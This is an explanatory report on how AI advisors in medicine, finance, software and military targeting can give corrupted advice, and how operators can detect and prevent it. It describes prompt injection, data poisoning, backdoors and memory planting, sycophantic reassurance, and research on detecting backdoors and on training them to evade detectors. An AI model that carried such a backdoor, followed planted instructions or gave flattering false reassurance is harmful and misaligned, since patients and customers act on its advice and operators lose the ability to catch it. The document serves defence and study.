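| Form | Likely causes | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Poisoned fine-tuning, altered system prompt, injected text | One added line in its prompt made GPT-4 recommend ibuprofen with warfarin to most patients | Laboratory |
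| Missing warning | Length limits, lost context, deleted records, hidden instructions | An assistant left a message about a deadline out of its summary of urgent emails | Laboratory |
| False reassurance | Sycophancy, stale data | BEACON gave patients with failing circulation a low risk score when they had no recent blood test | In service |
| Choice tilted to someone's profit | Planted memory, hidden loyalty | "Summarize with AI" buttons asked assistants to treat a company as a trusted source | In service, but nobody has measured the effect on advice |
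| Needless alarm | Input drift | A sepsis model went from flagging 9% of patients a day to 21% when Covid-19 arrived | In service |
| Visible nonsense | Server faults, random bit flips, crude backdoors | Thai greetings appeared in Claude's English answers | In service |

The causes are only tendencies. A single unlucky bit flip could in principle produce any of the six.

### Why believable errors do more damage than gibberish

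Gibberish limits its own damage, because people stop reading and ask someone else. A fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to stop.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that confident prose makes people more trusting, but found no study that had tested this directly. There is better evidence that the layout of an answer matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were given radiology cases with a language model's suggestions, some of them wrong. They followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the model's standard output, and 63% to 80% of the time when they saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses with the wrong one at the top. The list may have been so persuasive because a careful doctor would set out a difficult case the same way.

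People are also more likely to accept a targeted error because the advisor's good answers have earned their trust. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the same review, closely resembles this situation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

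These radiologists could see the image and knew how to read it, yet when the supposed AI was wrong, most of them were wrong most of the time too. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called *automation bias*, and a woman who can't check a drug interaction herself has even less protection against it.

### Medicine, money and software

A single wrong answer to a medical question can cause harm, because a patient who takes the wrong drug can't undo it. Patients who ask a chatbot also often have no doctor available to contradict it.

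Financial harm can be slow and almost invisible. Suppose a corrupted advisor steers a customer to a fund that charges 1.5% a year when a similar fund charges 0.2%. If both funds' investments grow at 5% a year before fees, £10,000 becomes, after 20 years,

$$10{,}000 \times 1.035^{20} \approx 19{,}900 \quad\text{or}\quad 10{,}000 \times 1.048^{20} \approx 25{,}500.$$

The customer has lost about £5,600, but on no particular day, and her statement shows that she nearly doubled her money.

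Insecure code usually works, so a programmer who accepts an assistant's bad suggestion and tests it will see it succeed. A login page with a security hole, for example, still lets the right people in. The harm falls mostly on people who never saw the advice. If an assistant recommends a package that an attacker wrote, one programmer's decision to use it can expose all of a company's customers. Packages also spread quickly, as the one that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded did.

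### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting software can also be an AI advisor, if it recommends targets and an officer decides whether to attack them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 120 of the dead were reportedly children.

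American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can check targets at once, and planners may have chosen some of them weeks earlier, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on the school.

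Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). Press reports also mention unheeded warnings. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military had not updated its record of it.

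Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the press reports. If Maven correctly processed an old record, its code could have worked as written and still produced a disastrous recommendation. That would be wear, the same failure as the pharmacy chatbot's outdated note from January that the mother takes no regular medicines. According to O'Connor, former officials believe that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

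But the cause is not established. Most of the accounts rely on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Headlines that the Pentagon "blames AI" also overstate the reported findings, in which the software is one factor among several. The people involved also have a stake in the explanation. Palantir sells the system, and an official who approved the strike would look better if a database were at fault.

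The review could settle some of this. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the review had been nearly finished for months and would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It had not appeared by 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Maven was acting as an advisor and someone accepted its advice, but he was not describing an official finding.

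It is also unclear whether analysts without Maven would have spared the school, since an old record can mislead people too. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check could help if it compares the record with recent images, but it will confirm the mistake if it relies on the same old record.

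### Few documented injuries

Apart from Minab, the public record contains very few confirmed injuries or losses from corrupted AI advice. Anthropic's account of its server bugs and Microsoft's account of the "Summarize with AI" buttons document none, and the most alarming GPT-4o conversations came from testers. The Florida lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice would not count as a case of corrupted advice even if the plaintiff won, because it concerns the product as OpenAI offered it.

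The closest thing to measured harm comes from electrocardiogram machines, a much older kind of advisor. These machines record the heart's electrical activity, and many also print a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of real cases in which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or thin the blood. Nobody had tampered with these machines, and the errors were presumably ordinary ones.

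The lack of cases is weak evidence that corrupted advice is harmless. If the woman's mother is admitted with a bleeding stomach, the hospital will record that she took ibuprofen with warfarin, but probably not that a chatbot approved it. Even if the family mentions the chatbot, someone would have to show that it was faulty that day and that a sound version would have answered differently.

### A hundred and twenty people a day

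An invented example shows how much harm could go unrecorded. An advisor answers 1,000,000 questions a day, each from a different person. A fault affects 0.8% of the answers, and 5% of the affected answers become harmful when they would otherwise have been sound. Of the people who get a harmful answer, 30% act on it. The number who do so each day is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.008 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 120.$$

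Each day, the fault affects 8,000 answers, makes 400 of them harmful and leads 120 people to do something they shouldn't. If it lasts 30 days, that makes 3,600 people. Most of them will be fine, because one ibuprofen tablet usually does not cause a serious bleed, even in someone on warfarin. If one in 50 is seriously harmed, that is two or three people a day.

If the same advisor without the fault gave harmful answers to 1% of all questions, and people acted on those just as often, ordinary error would lead about 3,000 people a day to act on harmful advice. The fault would add only 4% to that number.

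The formula also shows why the form of the error matters. If the fault produces only gibberish, the last number is close to zero and so is the harm, however many answers it spoils. A targeted attack can do a lot of harm through very few answers. Suppose an attack affects only the 0.01% of questions that are about a particular pair of drugs. If it makes 80% of those answers harmful and 60% of users believe them, it leads 48 people a day to act on bad advice. That is 40% as many as the general fault, from one-eightieth as many affected answers.

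### When everyone has the same advisor

Pharmacists also make mistakes, and in a large country 120 people a day might easily act on bad advice from humans. But a single fault that affects 120 people is different from 120 separate mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 pharmacists each advise one patient a day about warfarin, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About 100 patients get bad advice each day, usually between 80 and 120. If all 10,000 patients instead ask one chatbot that has a 1% chance each day of being wrong about warfarin, the long-run average is still 100 a day, but all 10,000 get bad advice on the same day, about once every 100 days. Hospitals can cope with a small, steady number of bleeding patients much better than with thousands in a week.

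A second opinion from the same model also gives little protection. If one pharmacist is wrong, an independent colleague still has only a 1% chance of making the same mistake, so asking both removes nearly all the risk. But if the woman's sister asks the same chatbot, she will probably get the same wrong answer. The sister may use a different app that runs on the same model, and then the two of them will think they have checked the advice.

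Bad advice is normally easier to notice because it differs from what other people advise. A pharmacist who keeps approving ibuprofen for patients on warfarin, for example, stands out from other pharmacists. If they all consult the same faulty AI advisor, they can all make the same mistake, so nobody's advice looks unusual.

In financial markets, an advisor's users can make one another's losses worse. One customer wrongly told to sell a fund loses a little, but if the advisor tells 100,000 customers to sell it on the same morning, their selling pushes the price down, and those who sell last lose the most. Customers who ignored the advice and kept the fund also lose money on paper.

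One advantage of a shared fault is that the AI's operator can correct it for everybody at once, whereas someone would have to talk to 100 careless pharmacists one by one.

### Do doctors catch flawed advice?

The figure of 30% in the example was invented. Several trials have tried to measure how often people follow bad advice, mostly with doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They had optional access to diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the suggestions unaltered, and for the other half the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

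According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors named up to three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. They could earn partial credit. Doctors given sound AI suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%.

The gap between these averages is 11.6 points, but the trial reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that allows for other things that affect the scores, such as a doctor's experience or the difficulty of a case. It can be larger than the raw gap if the group that got the flawed advice was slightly stronger to begin with, which can easily happen by chance when each group has only 22 people. Suppose those doctors would have averaged 87.3% with sound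 suggestions. The errors then cost them

$$87.3 - 73.3 = 14.0$$

points, and a simple comparison of the two groups hides 2.4 of them. Unfinished cases could have a similar effect, because the raw averages would then cover a different mix of cases in each group. The same pattern appears in how often the doctor's final choice of diagnosis was correct. That was 90.5% with sound suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, a raw gap of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3.

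Both comparisons probably understate the effect of a flawed suggestion, because the averages include three cases in which everyone had sound suggestions. If the errors did no harm in those three, they caused a loss of about 28 points in each of the others. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater still among doctors who read a flawed suggestion.

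The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other studies suggest that it is. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what people achieved alone, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The same article reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Both findings suggest that patients who ask a chatbot at home are more likely than specialists to accept wrong advice.

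Experience may not teach people which answers to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with practising physicians. An AI system wrongly labelled some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as barely sensitive. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which showed that the two groups responded equally, but they still had trouble learning that the labels were wrong. Real feedback is usually much worse, since a pharmacist, for example, may never hear what happened to the patient.

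### Do warnings help?

A cheap precaution is to tell users that the advisor makes mistakes. The evidence for it is mixed.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy without help, and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in a third, people given the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

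The participants then did the task without the AI so that the researchers could test whether its mistakes would stay with them. In the researchers' earlier work, people kept making the system's characteristic error after they stopped using it. Warnings reduced this effect. If it also happens outside the laboratory, a pharmacist who spent a month with a faulty advisor may keep giving some of its bad advice after the operator has repaired the advisor.

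Warnings can also make people ignore good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI system gave its opinion, and the researchers described it as 95% accurate, as 70% accurate or as of unknown accuracy. In fact it was always the same system, right about 93% of the time. The paper reports its results as odds, which work out as follows for a typical participant and pair of photographs:

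| | Told the AI was 95% accurate | Told the AI was 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The lower figure made people nearly seven points better at rejecting wrong advice and slightly worse at accepting right advice. Because the AI was right 13 times out of 14, the small loss outweighed the large gain, though overall performance did not differ significantly. On these numbers, general distrust improves overall performance only when more than about one answer in eight is wrong. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers is far below that level.

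Making people ask for the advice did not help either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), the same group's next study, 80 participants either saw the AI's opinion automatically or could press a key to see it. When they had the key, they pressed it for about a quarter of the pairs and were then more inclined to agree with the AI, but their overall performance did not change. People who consult a chatbot have also chosen to ask, so they too may be more inclined to agree with the advice.

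More specific cues look more promising, because they tell people which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such cues in a second trial, with 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

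This trial used a newer model and a different comparison, so it doesn't show that the cues recover about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. The interval is also wide, and because the group got both cues together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The two cues would probably have very different effects when advice is corrupted. The benchmark score describes a sound model and would stay the same when a server fault began, so it could make users more trusting just when the advice had become faulty. The light should be more useful, because a fault on one company's servers does not affect its competitors' models. But it might well stay green for a falsehood that all of the models had learned from the web.

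### Tests without real patients

Most randomised trials have used written cases or similarly structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. These trials may overstate how often doctors follow bad advice in practice, because doctors probably check less carefully when a mistake can't harm a patient. A real patient can also contradict the advisor, for instance by mentioning a symptom that doesn't fit.

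But other features of the trials made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. The physicians in Pakistan had just completed a course on evaluating AI output, and they had more than 12 minutes for each case, with no other patients waiting. They also met errors in half of their cases, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. Someone using an advisor that is nearly always right would have much less reason to be on guard when it failed.

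It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. The electrocardiogram study helps somewhat because it involved real patients. Clinicians in that study accepted a quarter of the wrong readings, about the same share as the radiology physicians who saw a model's standard output, and a much smaller share than the physicians who saw a ranked list or the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. No comparable figure exists for patients who ask a chatbot at home.

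## How can corrupted advice be detected?

Even doctors often miss an AI advisor's mistakes, so the operator of the pharmacy chatbot can't rely on the woman using it to notice one. The operator can instead compare the stored model with the approved one, or today's answers with earlier ones.

### Checking the files

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The operator computes the hash of the weights file when the maker approves it and again each time a server loads it. If the hashes differ, the file has changed. Nobody has published a way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

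The same check works on the system prompt and the serving software. The operator has to store the approved hash where an intruder who replaces the weights can't also replace the hash.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the maker approved. The check can't detect poisoning that happened before approval. It also can't detect a bit that flips in memory after the server loads the model, because the file on disk stays the same.

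### Checking the copy in memory

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects bit flips in the loaded copy of a model by giving it a fixed test input and having it compute one token. The software compares the last layer's output, before any random sampling, with the output recorded when the model was sound. A changed weight alters the output of its own layer, and later layers carry the difference forward, so any mismatch suggests a fault.

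The researchers flipped random bits in ten models, 500,000 times in each. A longer test input caught more of the flips but took more time. The times below are for a check after every user's request.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

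Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits, like the one that turns 0.5 into 0.50049. They did not meaningfully change perplexity, but perplexity is an average, so a change in one answer could go unnoticed.

The check also caught every case of two published attacks that flip 5 to 25 bits to disable a model's safety training. Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test it against the subtler attack by Guo and colleagues, which planted a false claim about who the first president was with as few as three bit flips. If each flip had an independent 5% chance of going undetected, all three would go undetected only once in 8,000 attempts.

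The test can miss some faults. If a particle strike corrupts one multiplication while the chatbot is answering the woman, the fault is over before the test runs. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, so a short test input may never use the damaged one. The ten models in the experiment all use every weight for each token.

### Checking the answers

When the fault is in the serving software, the operator has to test the advisor's output, usually by asking it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of the approved version. The number of questions needed depends on what the fault does.

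Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first. If it leaves an unmistakable mark, such as Thai in an English answer, the chance of seeing at least one marked answer among $n$ random ones is $1 - 0.992^n$. For this to reach 95%, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.992} \approx 373.$$

Now suppose the fault leaves no mark, but lowers accuracy on the affected requests from 90% to 80%. Average accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points, from $p_1 = 0.9$ to $p_2 = 0.8992$. A tester who compares one sample of answers from before the fault with another from after it needs, in each sample,

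$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ million}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the fault affected 16% of requests, as Anthropic's fault did in its worst hour, about 5,900 answers in each sample would be enough.

The tester can do better by asking exactly the same questions both times, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend. Most questions get the same score before and after, so only those whose score flips carry any information. If a share $p$ of the scores flip, the number of questions needed is about

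$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

If 2% of scores flip, this comes to about 245,000. Some scores flip even when nothing is wrong. Kübler and colleagues set a model to temperature zero and reran it or moved it to different chips, and rounding differences flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores. When they made the model's answers slightly random, about 20% of its scores on a difficult set of questions flipped in each run, which would remove most of the advantage.

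The team reports detecting a drop of 0.3 points with about 20,000 questions, though the evidence was borderline. They counted a drop as real if any one of three statistical tests was significant at the 5% level, a rule that could in theory produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. They also found a much larger drop, from 57.2% for one model to 17.7% for its compressed version, apparently because of a bug in the serving software.

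To save time, they suggest removing questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these results rarely change. That makes sense for detecting general decline but is risky for an advisor. A sound chatbot may always answer the warfarin question correctly, so the operator would remove it, even though a targeted attack would change that answer.

All these numbers hold only if a test question is as likely to be affected by the fault as a patient's question. Anthropic's routing tended to keep sending requests to the same server, so hundreds of test questions sent over one connection might all have gone to a healthy one.

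### Is it still the same model?

A pharmacy that rents its model from another company can't hash the weights, but it can still test whether the service is running the model it paid for.

One method, *model equality testing*, is to give the service and a trusted copy of the model the same prompts, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that when Gao and colleagues audited services offering Meta's Llama models this way, a third of the services deviated from the reference weights. A deviation can come from a fault or an attack, but the company may also have compressed the model to save money.

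Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper test. The auditor sends the single letter "x" several times and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The auditor repeats this later and compares the averages. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions, and there are $m$ tokens, the difference is

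$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert \bar a_i - \bar b_i \rvert.$$

The auditor shuffles the two sets of replies together many times, recalculating $S$ each time, to see whether the original $S$ is larger than chance would produce. Running this check every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The check was also better at distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

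A reply to the prompt "x" can reveal a change in medical advice because ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly all the weights a little. The test might therefore detect a backdoor that someone added after the first measurement, even if the auditor didn't know the trigger, but the researchers did not try this. An edit to one fact in one layer would be harder to detect because it can leave the reply to "x" almost unchanged.

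Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found many likely changes, including nine across 14 services from one provider. But their method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, so that a slight change in the model can change which one it outputs.

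*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, and an "x" every hour is easy to recognise. That paper's test uses ordinary prompts instead, as does *API-TAIL* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found unofficial resellers whose "GPT-5" answered differently from the official one. It cautions that passing such a test does not certify a service. Failing it shows only that something changed, so the pharmacy still has to find out whether the advice got worse.

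### Watching for drift

Test questions can't show that patients have started asking about different things. For that, the operator has to monitor real use, as Clalit did with its blood tests. Frequent checks create a problem of their own. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

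Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, get around this by treating monitoring as a series of bets with imaginary money. The software starts with a *calibration set*, a sample of texts from before any change. Before each new text arrives, it uses the earlier ones to choose a score $f_t$ that should be higher if its current guess about the change is right. The return on the bet is the new text's score minus the average score in the calibration set:

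$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i).$$

The money after $t$ texts is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t),$$

where the 1 in the first bracket is a new unit of money added at every step, and $\lambda$ keeps each bet small enough that one loss can't use up everything. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the only expected growth is that one new unit per text. Reaching 1,000 by luck therefore takes at least 1,000 texts on average, and an operator who sets the alarm there can look at the total as often as he likes. Strictly, the guarantee requires a very large calibration set, but in the experiments 30 texts were enough.

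Suppose that 10% of the chatbot's sound answers about painkillers leave out the bleeding warning, and the software bets, with $\lambda = 0.5$, that omissions have become more common. Each omission multiplies the money by 1.45, and each answer with the warning multiplies it by 0.95. At the old rate, the money doesn't grow on average, since $0.1 \times 1.45 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 1$. If a fault makes half of the answers omit the warning, the money typically grows by about 17% per answer and passes 1,000 after roughly 30 answers.

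Zhou and colleagues tested the method on data from UCSF, a San Francisco hospital system where doctors edit notes drafted by an AI scribe. They used rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe. Monitors that revised their guesses detected the update much sooner than monitors with a fixed idea of what to look for. One version, in which a language model proposed the guesses as yes-or-no questions, found that doctors had become less likely to restructure the drafts or delete irrelevant material. Many of the rheumatologists agreed that the notes had improved.

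The alarm in this case was for an improvement, but it could easily have been misread, because doctors also make fewer edits when they stop checking the drafts carefully. The researchers warn that a language model may identify something that only occurs alongside the real cause, so a person still has to investigate. The monitor would also miss any corruption already present in the calibration set.

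### Searching for backdoors

A model with a backdoor can pass any number of tests that don't include the trigger. Testers can't practically try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and a trigger can also be a subject or a style of writing.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean versions. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean versions'. On one of the four, a test of truthfulness, scores rose by up to 10 points for some kinds of backdoor. A hospital that saw only the poisoned model would have little reason to be suspicious of a good truthfulness score.

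Researchers have tried to find backdoors by inspecting the model itself. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on this for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, which was more successful but takes far more computing. They call backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. They also found that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, so a strange reaction to some phrase doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

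Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data, especially the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation, which can make the model repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. It then tests suspicious fragments of this text. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner need not recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

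The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a hospital could use it on an open model but not on ChatGPT. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that made a chatbot recommend one painkiller in many different ways would be harder to find.

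Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search, which tested about 24,000 random tokens along with the planted trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, but a real defender might not have the trigger to include. Methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never found the planted one. They found *jailbreaks* instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

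Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for a backdoor without having to guess its exact trigger. They train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and see where their internal numbers differ most.

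One of their test models turned inappropriately romantic when a user revealed acute emotional distress. The two models' numbers differed far more on such prompts than on merely similar ones. This is encouraging for advisors, because a patient could trigger that kind of backdoor without a secret password. But the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to each trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The collection might contain no prompts close to a rarer trigger.

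An operator can also watch for a backdoor while the advisor is running. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the hidden behaviour is probably about to begin. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that did this almost perfectly on models built for the purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a different method to read the internal state and had similar success with harmless triggers that switched a model from English to French or German. The operator wouldn't have to find the trigger beforehand, because the patient's message would contain it.

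In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. An attacker who knows the detection method can try to train a backdoored model to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector but could not without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to resemble clean ones internally on ordinary prompts. This usually ruined backdoors that made a model obey harmful requests, but some backdoors that made its answers more negative survived.

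### Complaints and second opinions

Many failures are found only when a person notices them. Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is one researcher's classification, and the true share is probably higher because a failure that nobody discovers can't become a public incident.

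Complaints are a weak signal of a subtle fault. Suppose an advisor answers a million questions a day and users complain about one sound answer in 1,000. The operator gets about 1,000 complaints a day, and that number typically varies by about 30 by chance. If a fault affects 0.8% of answers and users complain about those answers ten times as often, it adds 72 complaints a day. The operator might notice the increase after a few days, unless a news story about faulty chatbots had prompted more people to complain. If the wrong answers are fluent enough that nobody doubts them, the fault adds no complaints.

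The operator could instead have a second model check every answer. Suppose a fault makes 80 of every 10,000 yes-or-no answers wrong, the rest are right, and the second model is independently wrong on about 10% of questions. It will disagree with about 72 of the 80 corrupted answers, but also with about 992 correct ones. Only about 7% of its alarms will be real, and staff who have to investigate them all may soon start ignoring them.

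Agreement between the two models can also mislead, even if they come from different companies. For example, if the software gives both models the same forged drug leaflet, both may base their advice on it.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest rewording a question and checking that the answer stays the same. This could expose a fault that scrambles answers at random. But when Han and colleagues edited models to plant a falsehood, the models kept producing it even when the wording changed.

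## How can an advisor be protected and put right after a failure?

An operator usually detects a fault only after some people have received bad advice, so it is better to prevent faults. Each defence works against only some causes of corruption.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it helps against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording where training data came from | Text from unreliable sources, or from a model with a hidden trait | A lie in the comments of a reputable website |
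| Signing the model | Someone swapping or editing the file after approval | Poison that went in before approval, and bits that flip in memory |
| Having two people approve each prompt change | One employee rewriting the instructions alone | A mistake that both people miss |
| Using hardware that no other customer shares | Rowhammer attacks from another customer's program | Ageing and defective chips |
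| Keeping instructions apart from documents | Hidden commands in web pages and letters | False facts in the same pages and letters |
| Letting users inspect memories | Planted notes that look odd | Planted notes that look like the user's own, and true notes that have gone out of date |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the web address and collection time of the pages they train on, so that they can trace any poison found later. They also recommend recording which model wrote any synthetic text, because subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting weights.

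Developers filter the data too, but a filter has to be extremely good. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000, which is still possible for someone who can automate it. Stricter filters tend to throw away a lot of harmless text, which makes the model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers should sometimes plant known bad samples in their own data to check that the filter still catches them, since an insider might have weakened it.

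A *signature* ties a model file to its maker. The maker uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder can replace a file and the hash stored beside it, but can't produce a valid signature for the new file without the secret key.

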